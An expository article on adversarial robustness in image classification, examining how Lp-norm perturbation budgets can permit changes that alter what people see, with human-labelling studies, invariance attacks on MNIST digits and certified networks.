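The class-change distance depends on the norm and on the picture. A single budget for a whole dataset is below every picture's class-change distance only if it is below the smallest one.

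The definition also leaves out pictures that an attacker has merely ruined. For example, a budget of 0.5 permits an even grey picture, which people would give no label, so it doesn't count as a change of class. A ball smaller than ε*(x) can therefore still contain pictures with no right answer. In experiments that make people pick a class, someone who can't tell what a picture shows has to guess, and a wrong guess looks the same in the results as seeing another class.

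### When a distance agrees with human labels

Tramèr and colleagues also define what it would mean for a distance to agree with people. Take any image x, any image x₁ that people put in the same class as x, and any image x₂ that they put in a different class. The distance agrees with human labels if x₁ is always closer to x than x₂ is:

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x)

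A distance is misaligned if this fails for even one choice of x, x₁ and x₂. The goldfinch example shows that L2 is misaligned, because the noisy goldfinch is no closer to the original than the pineapple is.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives another example, listing pairs of handwritten MNIST digits from different classes that are unusually close together. One pair, a 7 and a 9, has an L1 distance of 19.9 and an L2 distance of 3.21. Noise that moves all 784 values by 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, has an L1 length of 235 and an L2 length of 8.4, so the 7 is closer to the 9 than to a noisy copy of itself by both measures.

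L-infinity orders this case correctly, because the noisy copy is at a distance of 0.3 and the 9 is at 0.996. But a single white dot in the black corner of a digit has an L-infinity size of 1, the maximum, and people would still read the same digit. L0 counts the changed values, so it correctly treats the dot as a small change but wrongly treats the noise as a large one. Goodfellow also notes that uniform noise is the worst case for L0 and L1, and that they can do better in other examples.

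Borji points out that a slightly rotated or shifted image may be a large Lp distance from the original, although people can hardly tell the two apart. This can happen with all of these norms because most pixels now hold a value that used to belong to a neighbour. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give figures for two small photographs, a dog and a horse, that another group had shifted and rotated. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, at least one by 0.87 or more, and the L2 distance was at least 15.83. That is nine times the largest L2 distance that the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows. People still see a dog and a horse, but a classifier took the dog for a cat and the horse for a truck.

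Measures designed to follow human judgments can fail in the same way. Sharif and colleagues tested SSIM, on which a higher score means greater similarity. Pictures of two different animals scored 0.89, while one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it scored 0.77. A portrait of the actress Judi Dench scored 0.95 against a version with the actor Daniel Craig's face swapped in and 0.87 against a noisy version, so replacing her face counted as a smaller change than adding noise.

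### The choice of budget

A misaligned distance creates a dilemma for anyone setting a budget. Suppose the pineapple is the picture from another class that is closest to the goldfinch, so ε* is 19, and a copy of the goldfinch with stronger noise is at a distance of 25.

With a budget of 10, every picture in the ball may well show a goldfinch, and a classifier that labels them all "goldfinch" would then be right. But the noisy copy, at a distance of 25, is outside the ball, so neither the training nor the test covers it. The classifier may get that picture wrong even though people recognize it easily.

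With a budget of 25, the ball contains both the noisy copy and the pineapple. A classifier that is robust within this budget gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong about the pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues use the term "invariance adversarial example" for a picture like this, where the human label has changed but the classifier's answer has not.

A classifier trained with the smaller budget might still recognise the noisy goldfinch, if it has learned what goldfinches look like. With the larger budget, any classifier that meets the robustness requirement on the pineapple photograph must make an error there. A budget that is too small leaves some failures untested, but one that is too large makes a correct answer count as a failure, so a score from the smaller budget is less misleading.

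Sharif and colleagues consider setting a separate threshold for each picture. This could keep the pineapple out of the goldfinch's ball without shrinking the ball around every other picture, but it would require either an automatic way to find each threshold or a person to judge every picture. It also would not solve the problem of the shifted dog, which is much farther from its original than many pictures of other things could be.

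Combining distance measures has similar limits. A test that accepts only perturbations that are small by both of two measures still rejects every harmless change that either measure rejects. A test that accepts perturbations that are small by either one still accepts every change of class that either measure accepts. Sharif and colleagues therefore warn that combining flawed measures may not fix their flaws.

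Researchers have also begun to study large changes that leave a classifier's answer the same. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes an attack that uses the classifier's original answer as its target and searches among large perturbations. The paper calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations helps against this attack.

### Why nobody can simply build a better distance

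A distance measure that agreed with human labels on every image would remove the dilemma. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, by showing how to turn either one into the other.

Someone with such a distance could classify pictures perfectly using only one labelled example of each class, which means ten examples for CIFAR-10 or 1,000 for ImageNet. They would measure a new picture's distance to each example and answer with the class of the closest. The answer would always be right because, by the definition, the example from the picture's own class is closer than any other.

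Someone with a perfect classifier could use it to define a distance that agrees with human labels. The distance between two pictures would be 0 if the classifier puts them in the same class and 1 if it does not. Any two pictures of goldfinches would then be at distance 0, and any picture of a goldfinch would be at distance 1 from any picture of a pineapple.

The argument uses a demanding definition of agreement, which requires a close-up of a goldfinch to be nearer to a goldfinch in flight than to any picture of anything else. The usual justification for an epsilon-ball requires much less. It only requires that people still see the original class in every picture within a small radius of an ordinary photograph. A pixel norm can meet that requirement if the radius is small enough. At 1/255, for instance, people almost always missed the perturbations in the bird study by Redgrave and Czajka.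 So the proof allows for safe budgets, but it rules out an easily computed distance with a threshold that separates every harmless change from every change of class.

A distance computed by a neural network can be better than a pixel norm, but it is probably not completely reliable, because computing a completely reliable distance would require solving the same problem that the classifiers under test do not reliably solve.

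### Why direction matters more as the budget grows

As we add more and more of a perturbation to the goldfinch picture, its direction determines whether people soon see another class or only a noisier goldfinch. The class-change distance is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the class. If the attacker's budget is below this distance, no permitted perturbation can change the class, whatever its direction. If the budget is above it, one perturbation can produce a pineapple while another of the same length produces only a grainy goldfinch.

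Random noise is very unlikely to move a picture along the short route. In a space of n values, a random perturbation typically moves the picture only about 1/√n of the perturbation's length along any one direction chosen beforehand. For an ImageNet picture, √n is 388. Noise with a length of 19.4 therefore moves the goldfinch about 0.05 towards or away from the particular pineapple that is 19.4 away, which is roughly a quarter of one percent of the distance. The noise typically moves the goldfinch just as little towards any other pineapple.

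The same arithmetic applies to small areas of a picture. Take two neighbouring blocks of 10 by 10 pixels in a smooth grey wall. If an attacker raises every pixel in one block by 16 levels and lowers every pixel in the other by 16, the blocks differ by 32 levels, with a straight edge between them. If the attacker instead raises or lowers each pixel by 16 at random, the changes mostly cancel. Each block's average brightness typically moves by 16/√100, or 1.6 levels, which leaves the two averages about 2.3 levels apart, and the viewer sees grain but no edge. Both perturbations change every pixel by exactly 16 levels, so they have the same size under every Lp norm.

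People recognise things mostly by their edges. An attacker can make a texture by repeating edges at regular intervals, or a shape by arranging them along an outline. Borji adds that removing a few important edges or corners can alter what people see with only a small Lp change, because the norm gives a pixel on an outline no more weight than one in the background.

With a budget of 1 or 2 levels, even a perfectly arranged pattern is faint beside the edges in the photograph. As the budget rises, the pattern gains contrast and can weaken the picture's own edges. Random noise of the same size also gets stronger, but it still cancels out over any area larger than a few pixels. The gap between the most harmful direction and a typical one therefore widens with the budget, until the changes are large enough to hide the picture whatever their pattern.

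### A tabby cat and a shower curtain

Computer-graphics artists use simple formulas to generate patterns such as wood grain and marble. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and colleagues (2018) added two kinds of such patterns, Perlin noise and Gabor noise, to photographs. They made Perlin noise by placing random gradients on a grid, blending between the grid points, and passing the result through a sine function to produce distinct bands. They made Gabor noise by adding together many small striped patches. Generating either kind takes only a few settings and no knowledge of the classifier.

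Co and colleagues tested the patterns on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. They compared 1,000 patterns of each kind with 10,000 random perturbations that raised or lowered every value by 16 levels. These random perturbations have the largest Lp norms the budget allows, apart from small losses where a value is already close to black or white.

The table shows the error rates of the Inception V3 classifier, which misclassified 22.3% of the unaltered photographs.

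| Perturbation | Lowest error | Median error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, value by value | 26.0% | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| Gabor noise | 24.7% | 49.1% | 61.8% |
| Perlin noise | 26.4% | 57.7% | 73.2% |

All 10,000 random perturbations gave error rates within two points of one another, but the choice of Perlin pattern mattered a great deal. The worst Perlin pattern raised the error rate by about 51 points over unaltered photographs, compared with less than 6 for the worst random perturbation.

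The paper opens with a picture of a tabby cat that a classifier labelled "shower curtain" after such a pattern was added. Tramèr and colleagues cite this picture as a case where a perturbation of 16/255 is enough to make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. "Shower curtain" is an ImageNet class, so on this reading the classifier's new answer would be defensible.

Co and colleagues, by contrast, thought the cat in their own picture was still a cat and the classifier had made a mistake. They limited the L-infinity norm of the perturbation so that it would not drastically alter the picture, and they relied on this limit instead of checking that the true class had stayed the same.

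Neither paper reports asking people what the picture shows. After the change, the classifier gave "shower curtain" a probability of only 0.236, followed by "tabby" at 0.157, "tiger cat" at 0.122 and "Egyptian cat" at 0.075. The three kinds of cat add up to 0.354, so the classifier still gave more probability to a cat than to a shower curtain. The picture is better evidence that patterns can bring in the texture of another class than that people would stop seeing the cat.

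Most of the patterns did not push photographs towards one particular class. For about 90% of the Gabor patterns, no single wrong label applied to more than 9% of the photographs. One exception was a Gabor pattern that made the classifier answer "window screen" for 37.8% of the photographs it got wrong. A striped or meshed pattern like this may resemble a real object, but most of the patterns seem to have disrupted recognition without adding a recognisable object.

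Co and colleagues mention that, at the same Lp norm, patterns with broad, widely spaced bands appear more visible to people than patterns with fine ones. This fits the example of the two grey blocks, because broad bands give each area of the picture a consistent change in brightness.

### People shown two kinds of attack at the same distance

Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, one for each common norm, with 399 participants from the United States in total. Each participant looked at 25 pictures, chose one of ten labels for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The pictures were tiny, so participants saw each one at its original size and at two and four times that size. They took about six minutes on average, or roughly 14 seconds per picture. They had more time than participants in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed,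 Shankar and colleagues, 2018), which found that perturbations could influence people's answers when they saw pictures only briefly.

In each study, Sharif and colleagues divided participants into three groups. The first saw unaltered pictures, the second saw versions altered to fool a neural network with no attempt to mislead people, and the third saw versions altered to mislead both. The two sets of altered pictures were about equally far from the originals. Each participant saw only one kind of picture, so nobody could work out what an altered picture showed by remembering the original.

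The networks, which Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained and released for MNIST and CIFAR-10, were among the most robust available at the time. Sharif and colleagues expected that attacks that could fool them would fool other networks too.

The L0 study used 75 MNIST digits. An existing attack, which searches for the few pixels with the most influence on the network's answer, succeeded on 68 of the digits and changed 4.90% of the pixels on average. For the pictures meant to mislead people, a member of the team edited each digit by hand in a photo editor while watching the network's answers, and tried to change as few pixels as possible. These edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, or about 35 out of 784.

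The other two studies used 100 CIFAR-10 photographs each. In the L2 study, every altered picture was at a distance of exactly 6 from its original. Sharif and colleagues started the attack from a picture at that distance, choosing one with a high SSIM score if they wanted people to recognise the result and a low score if they did not. They then followed the network's gradient, resetting the length of the perturbation to 6 after each step. In the L-infinity study, they used PGD with an epsilon of 0.1 (about 25/255) and adjusted the picture after each step to raise or lower its SSIM score.

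The table gives the average share of answers that matched the original label.

| Pictures | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network only | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | under 5% of pixels, on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In every row, the two kinds of altered picture differ from the originals by about the same amount, but people's accuracy on them differs by at least 32 points. The gap is largest for the digits, where the hand-made changes reduced accuracy to 3% even though they were slightly smaller than the automatic ones, which had no measurable effect.

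The low scores have different explanations for digits and for photographs. In the study by Sharif and colleagues, people were confident in their answers for the hand-edited digits, with an average rating of 4.19, compared with 4.47 for unaltered digits. The most common answer for each edited digit never matched the original label, so the edits had changed the class.

People who saw the misleading photographs were much less confident in their answers, averaging 2.97 in the L2 study and 3.04 in the L-infinity study, compared with 4.31 and 4.45 for unaltered photographs. They had to choose one of the ten classes even if they couldn't make anything out. If they either recognised the original class or guessed at random among the ten, an accuracy of 36% would mean that they recognised it about 29% of the time. In that case, many of the pictures had become illegible. But if some of the wrong answers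 came from people who really saw another animal or vehicle, those pictures had changed class. We cannot tell from accuracy and average confidence how many pictures were of each kind.

Tramèr and colleagues cite the L-infinity result as showing that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. The result supports this if "fool" means preventing people from giving the original label, but it doesn't show that people saw some other class. This distinction matters less for a robustness test, because the original label is a poor standard either way. If a classifier fails on an illegible picture of a frog, a person would fail on it too.

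In the L2 study, people recognised pictures altered only to fool the network almost as well as the originals. Sharif and colleagues took this as support for a distance of 6, which they had chosen by experiment because the literature offered no accepted limit. In the L-infinity study, accuracy on such pictures fell from 91% to 79%, even though the procedure was meant to keep them similar to the originals. An attack at 25/255 can therefore begin to affect people even when it is meant only to fool the network.

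These distances are well above today's usual budgets for CIFAR-10. An L-infinity distance of 0.1 is just over three times the usual 8/255, and an L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. Sharif and colleagues chose sizes from earlier work where they could. They acknowledge that lower thresholds might make it impossible to mislead people, but point out that they might also prevent attacks on the networks from succeeding. They argue that the norms and thresholds in earlier papers would have permitted pictures that people no longer recognise. They do not claim that the adversarial examples in those papers were visibly altered.

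The search for misleading photographs was also fairly crude, because lowering SSIM makes a picture less similar to its original without steering it towards anything people would recognise. For the digits, a person chose what to draw, which probably helps explain why nearly everyone saw something else. A search aimed at a specific other class might also change what people see in photographs.

### From one CIFAR-10 class to another

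Adversarially trained networks provide such a search. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained ordinary and robust networks and attacked both with PGD, using budgets far larger than those in training. For CIFAR-10, they trained the robust network against L-infinity perturbations of 4/255 and attacked it with a budget of 0.125, about 32/255. For another robust network, they used an L2 budget of 0.314 in training and 4.7 in the attack.

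The attacks on ordinary networks produced noisy versions of the original pictures, while attacks with the same budgets on robust networks produced pictures that often looked like members of another class. The attacker followed the same procedure in both cases, and only the network supplying the gradient differed.

Tsipras and colleagues offer an explanation using a simplified two-class classification problem. One strong feature has the value +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. Many weak features each vary widely but lean very slightly towards the correct class. With 10,000 weak features, a spread of 1 and a lean of 0.03, each weak feature is of little use alone, but their average is right more than 99% of the time. This is because averaging cancels out the random variation while preserving the lean.

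An ordinary classifier relies on that average. An attacker can reverse its sign by shifting every weak feature by 0.06 in the wrong direction, which changes the average from +0.03 to −0.03. A random shift of +0.06 or −0.06 in each feature would typically move the average by only 0.0006. A classifier trained to withstand this attack has to ignore the weak features and settle for the strong one, which is right 95% of the time. To fool it, the attacker must push the strong feature past zero, which takes a change of more than 1.

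Suppose the strong features of a photograph are ones people also use, such as outlines, and the weak ones are slight regularities that people ignore. An attack on an ordinary network would then change many slight regularities, which people would see as grain, while an attack on a robust network would have to change the outlines, so people would see a different object. Tsipras and colleagues found support for this in the networks' gradients, which looked like noise for ordinary networks and followed visible edges for robust ones.

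*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows the same contrast for ImageNet photographs that an attacker pushed towards classes such as "dog", again with budgets much larger than those in training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that attacks on networks using randomized smoothing also produce images resembling the target class. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on one particular way of making a network robust.

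Tsipras and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye and did not test it on people, so there is no figure for how many viewers would name the new class. They still wrote that perturbations of this size could truly change the class, and that training against them would therefore be impossible. Later groups nevertheless set out to train CIFAR-10 networks to withstand perturbations of 32/255.

The same paper also contains smooth transitions between classes. Tsipras and colleagues blended each original with the picture the attack had produced, in varying proportions, and the intermediate pictures looked plausible. Blending scales down the perturbation, so halfway along a 32/255 transition no value has changed by more than 16/255. If people would give the final picture a new label, they must stop giving the original one somewhere along the way. The size of the perturbation at the point where they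 see the new class is an upper limit on the class-change distance for that picture, but the researchers didn't look for that point. A quarter of the way along, the perturbation has reached 8/255, the standard CIFAR-10 budget, but an attacker optimizing for exactly that size could choose a different direction.

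## Handwritten digits that people relabel after a permitted change

Tramèr and colleagues took 100 handwritten test digits from MNIST and searched the epsilon-ball around each one for a picture that people would read as a different digit. They then asked people to read these pictures, and also gave them to classifiers that earlier papers had presented as robust within the same budgets. They chose MNIST because it was the only image collection on which anyone had trained classifiers to withstand large perturbations, and many researchers considered robustness there close to solved.

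Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, arguing that networks ignore many changes that matter to the task, as well as reacting to changes that don't. Their definition put no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues added one because the attack is otherwise trivial. An attacker who wanted a picture that isn't an 8 but that the classifier calls an 8 could use any unaltered digit that it misreads as an 8. Tramèr and the same four colleagues presented a first version of the digit experiment in a workshop paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019).

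### How the attack redraws a digit

The attack does not consult the classifier it is meant to fool. It starts from a test digit, such as an 8, and looks for a cheap way to turn it into something else. For the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels, it works as follows:

1. Collect the training digits of the other nine classes, leaving out the 20% that look least typical.
2. Make many versions of each by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels, slanting it up to 20% and resizing it up to 50%. People should still read the same digit.
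3. Pick the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the paper's example, this is a 3.
4. Mark the pixels where the two pictures differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
5. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8, and use a neural network trained to generate digits to score how plausible each result is as a member of its class.

The last two steps trim the change. In the example, three clusters give eight combinations. Only one cluster matters for turning the 8 into a 3, while another just adds pixels to the bottom of the 3. Trimming halved the number of changed pixels on average.

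The L-infinity version is simpler. The attacker chooses the new class in advance (a 1 always becomes a 7 or a 4, for instance), finds a well-aligned training digit of that class, and moves each pixel towards it by at most epsilon. Trimming the changes would not help, because the limit applies to each pixel separately. Both versions took minutes per picture.

One of the researchers also made examples by hand, altering 50 random test digits until they seemed to show something else. The team built an image editor that kept the changes within the permitted limit.

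### How often people changed their answer

Forty people each labeled 100 digits, half of them unaltered and half chosen at random from the attacked images. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a digit other than the original. Everyone gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

| Norm | Size of change | Made by | Success rate |
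|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | median of 25 pixels | algorithm | 55% |
| L-infinity | 0.3 | algorithm | 21% |
| L-infinity | 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| L-infinity | 0.4 | algorithm | 37% |
| L-infinity | 0.4 | hand | 88% |

The 25 pixels are about 3% of the picture, and the median covers only the successful attacks.

The algorithm's success rates of 55% and 21% probably follow a looser rule than 70% agreement among viewers. In the 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues report that at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new digit for 48 of the 100 L0 pictures and on the original digit for 34, with no such agreement on the other 18. For the L-infinity pictures at 0.3, viewers agreed on a new digit for 14 and on the original for 74. Yet that paper's table already lists success rates of 55% and 21%, each seven points higher. The extra pictures may be ones where a new digit was the most common answer but fell short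 of 70%. The 2020 paper describes all 55 L0 successes as meeting the 70% rule, but it keeps the counts of 34 and 18, which brings the total to 107 pictures instead of 100.

Few people judged each picture. Forty people each read 50 altered digits, making 2,000 judgments in total. If those judgments covered all the attacks in the table, which produced at least 350 pictures, each picture received fewer than six judgments on average, so one person's answer could decide whether a picture met the rule.

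These uncertainties affect the exact rates more than the main result. At 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, people relabelled 14 of 100 digits even by the strict count. The rates are also minimums, because failing to find a change that makes people relabel a digit doesn't show that none exists. One person did all the editing, but this is a minor weakness because other people read the edited digits, and a more skilful editor could only have raised the rates.

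The contrast between each stroke and its background may explain why hand editing worked so much better at ε = 0.4 than at ε = 0.3. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black (0) or white (1). An editor can draw a new stroke on a black background with a brightness of up to ε, which gives it a contrast of ε. The editor can also fade an old stroke to 1 − ε and raise the black around it to ε, which leaves a contrast of 1 − 2ε. The two contrasts are equal at ε = 1/3. At 0.3, the old stroke is still easier to see, with a contrast of 0.4 compared with 0.3 for the new one. At 0.4, the new stroke has a contrast of 0.4 and the old one only 0.2.

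The algorithm cannot use this trick because it moves pixels towards a target digit, so pixels that are black in both images stay black. At an epsilon of 0.4, old strokes keep a contrast of 0.6 with the black background, while new strokes reach 0.4. This fits the algorithm's much lower success rate.

### Robust classifiers that kept the old label

Tramèr and colleagues then gave the relabelled pictures to published classifiers, to see how often each one noticed the new digit.

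In the table, L0 Sparse is a defence meant to withstand changes to a few pixels. ABS (analysis by synthesis) compares a picture with models of how each digit looks, and Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white. The last two rows are networks trained on PGD attacks with Mądry and colleagues' method. "Robust" is the classifier's accuracy under an ordinary attack. "Agrees" is the share of the relabelled pictures for which the classifier gave people's new label.

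| Classifier | L0 of 25: robust | L0: agrees | 0.3: robust | 0.3: agrees | 0.4: robust | 0.4: agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| L0 Sparse | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19% | 0% | 27% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| PGD, L-infinity 0.3 | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| PGD, L2 of 2 | 40% | 27% | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |

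At an epsilon of 0.3, the two classifiers with the highest robust accuracy, 92% and 77%, agreed with people on none of the relabelled pictures. At 0.4, Binary-ABS had a robust accuracy of 60% but agreed with people on only 8% of the relabelled pictures. The undefended network had no robustness and agreed with people most often in every column.

The undefended network agreed with people's labels more often at 0.4 than at 0.3, although people relabelled more pictures at 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues explain that once people have relabelled a picture, the classifier must change its label too in order to agree with them, and a smaller change to the picture is less likely to make it do so.

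The figures at 0.3 come from only 21 relabelled pictures, so 33% is about seven of them. The advantage of having no defence also depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 version, the baseline agreed with people on 54% of the relabelled L0 pictures, slightly less than ABS (58%) and the L-infinity PGD network (56%). It agreed with them on none of the L-infinity pictures. With that baseline, the L-infinity results show that robust classifiers fail, but they don't show that the defences made them worse.

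A second experiment gives better evidence on that point because it varies only the training. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of the same design on PGD attacks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, then tested them all on the same relabelled pictures. The larger the training budget, the less often the network agreed with people, and even budgets below 0.1 lowered agreement compared with no defence. Agreement also fell as the budget grew for networks trained to withstand L1 perturbations, as a stand-in for L0, and tested on the relabelled L0 pictures.

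The results at those small budgets are surprising, since robustness within 0.1 doesn't require a network to keep the same label after a change of 0.3. The protection from adversarial training stops near the training budget. A network trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% against PGD at 0.3, yet it was worse than an undefended network at detecting when a change of 0.3 had produced a new digit.

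### A correct proof about the wrong label

A certificate proves that no better attack would break the classifier. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained MNIST networks with CROWN-IBP, a method that makes such proofs easier to obtain. It builds on interval bound propagation (IBP), which follows a whole range of inputs through the network at once.

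Suppose one unit of a network computes 2a − b from two pixels, a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, and each pixel can change by at most 0.1. Then a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.7 and 0.9. The unit's output is lowest when a is low and b is high (2 × 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.1), and highest when a is high and b is low (2 × 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.5). If the next step replaces negative values with zero, the range becomes 0 to 0.5. Repeating this through every layer gives a range for each of the network's outputs.

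Finally, the method calculates a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each other class. If every bound is above zero, no permitted perturbation can change the answer. The ranges are often wider than necessary, so the method may fail to certify a digit that is safe from attack, but it never certifies an unsafe one. CROWN-IBP uses a tighter bound early in training, when the simple ranges are too loose to be useful, then gradually switches to the simple ones.

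At an epsilon of 0.4, Zhang and colleagues could not certify between 12.06% and 12.74% of the test digits, depending on the training settings. PGD attacks with 200 steps succeeded on 9.47–10.39%, so better proofs could have certified only slightly more digits for these networks.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the published network on their pictures. On the 100 automated examples at 0.4, it gave the original label for 96% and agreed with people on 63%. (They give the agreement as 60% in their introduction.) On the 50 hand-edited examples, it agreed with people on 12%, about the 10% expected from random guessing.

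People relabelled 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-edited ones. A program that always returned the original label would therefore agree with people on 63% of the first group and 12% of the second.

The proof is correct. For a certified test digit x with label y, it establishes that the network answers y for every picture z within 0.4 of x, whether or not z still looks like a y. Concluding that the network is 87% accurate under attack also requires assuming that people would answer y for every such z, and the hand-edited digits show that this assumption is usually false at 0.4. If x is an 8 and people read z as a 3, the certificate guarantees that the network gets z wrong. Tighter proofs or better training with the same 0.4 limit would guarantee more mistakes of this kind.

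### Features that are too robust

Jacobsen and colleagues describe a simple classifier that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. This barely affects its ordinary accuracy, since MNIST digits are almost purely black and white. It also removes almost any perturbation smaller than 0.5, because black raised to 0.4 becomes black again and white lowered to 0.6 becomes white again. The classifier is therefore very robust under L-infinity. But an attacker can use the same greys to turn a 1 into what people read as a 4. Thresholding removes the new strokes, so the classifier still labels the image a 1.

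The usual test set does not reveal the problem. MNIST digits are centred, upright and high in contrast, so even an endless supply of them might contain no digit drawn partly in grey. A classifier can rely on any property that predicts the label in such tidy data, even one people would never use. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In handwriting generally, this count is presumably a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, and changes of up to 0.4 hardly affect it.

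They call such properties overly robust features and use an invented classification problem to show how they arise. Each item has a hidden class z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and three sorts of features:

- x₁ is z/2, and its sign is what a person would go by;
- x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise;
- the remaining d features are noisy, with mean z/√d and variance k.

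In the real world, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ matches the class only 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless for predicting the class. But people who compile a dataset tend to leave out odd cases, which the model represents by reducing k to 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.02, x₂ matches the class about 99% of the time. In the model, a small share of the dataset's labels are also wrong, so even x₁ does not predict them perfectly.

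The most accurate classifier on this dataset combines all the features and nearly always agrees with a person. As in Tsipras and colleagues' two-class problem, an attacker can fool it by shifting every noisy feature by a small multiple of 1/√d. This doesn't change the sign of x₁, so the true class stays the same.

Another classifier uses only the sign of x₂. It is right about 99% of the time on the dataset, and it stays that accurate when an attacker can move every feature by up to 0.99, because x₂ starts at +1 or −1 and can't cross zero. But x₁ is only 0.5 from zero, so the same attacker can reverse its sign, which changes the true class, without changing the sign of x₂. Under that attack, the classifier's robust accuracy is still about 99% by the dataset's labels, but its agreement with people is 0%.

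The invented problem proves only that overly robust features can exist. The certified network is evidence that MNIST has them. On digits outside its training data, its predictions stayed the same under any change within a budget of 0.4, and they matched the original labels far better than they matched the labels people gave the altered digits.

### Adding rotations and relabelled digits to training

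In the invented problem, a trainer could prevent the mistake by randomly scrambling x₂ and the noisy features, leaving x₁ as the only reliable feature. Tramèr and colleagues tried something similar with digits. For each training digit, they chose ten small random rotations and shifts, ran 40 steps of PGD on each version, and trained the network on the resulting image that fooled it most. For budgets of 0.25 and above, training failed unless they started at 0.2 and raised the budget in stages.

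As expected, robust accuracy became harder to achieve as the budget grew. With a large budget, the network is trained to give the original label to pictures that people read differently, now in many positions and at many angles. Networks trained with rotations and shifts agreed with people on the relabelled digits more often than networks trained without them, but those trained with large budgets still agreed less often than an undefended network.

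Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on redrawn digits generated with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm, and compared two ways of labelling them. One set of 500 kept the label of the original digit. For another 500, they used the most common answer from ten people. They tested each network on unaltered digits, on 100 digits attacked by PGD at 0.3, and on 100 hand-edited digits from the earlier study.

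| Training | Unaltered digits | PGD at 0.3 | Agreement on hand-edited digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then redrawn digits with original labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial, then redrawn digits with original labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary, then redrawn digits with people's labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
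| Adversarial, then redrawn digits with people's labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| PGD and redrawn digits together, people's labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on the redrawn digits with their original labels did great damage, presumably because those labels were wrong whenever the redrawing had changed which digit people saw. With people's labels, training on the redrawn digits after adversarial training raised agreement from 57.9% to 67.0% but reduced robust accuracy by more than a third. Training on adversarial examples and redrawn digits together raised agreement further, with a smaller loss of robust accuracy.

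Rauter and colleagues calculate when the combined training is the best choice. If a share ψ of the attacks on a network are hand-edited digits and the rest are PGD, the network's overall score is ψ times the last column plus (1 − ψ) times the PGD column. The combined training scores highest when ψ is between 0.43 and 0.90. Plain adversarial training does better below that range, and ordinary training does better above it.

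None of the networks agreed with people more often than the one with ordinary training, so the extra examples repaired only part of the harm from adversarial training. The results also varied widely during training. At one point the combined method scored 87% against PGD and agreed with people 76% of the time, but choosing that point after seeing the test results would overstate its performance. Rauter and colleagues used one small network and only 500 redrawn digits, and they recommend trying other datasets and larger networks.

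*A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, the 2026 study of large changes that leave a classifier's answer the same, also tested digits. Its attack reached an L2 length of about 11, close to the maximum of 11.2 (28 × 0.4) that an L-infinity budget of 0.4 allows on MNIST. A second network that the attack had not targeted still gave the original label for 94% of the altered digits. The study takes this as a sign that the digits remained recognisable, which is plausible for an attack that does not aim at another digit. But it did not show these digits to people, and a classifier can keep the original label on pictures that people read differently, as the certified network does.

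### Digits and photographs

MNIST digits are unusually easy to change in ways that make people relabel them, because a faint grey line is easy to see on their empty background and one stroke is often enough to turn one digit into another. The MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are also nearly ten and nearly thirteen times the budget of 8/255 used for CIFAR-10 photographs. We therefore cannot use the relabelling rates for digits to estimate how many CIFAR-10 pictures change class at 8/255.

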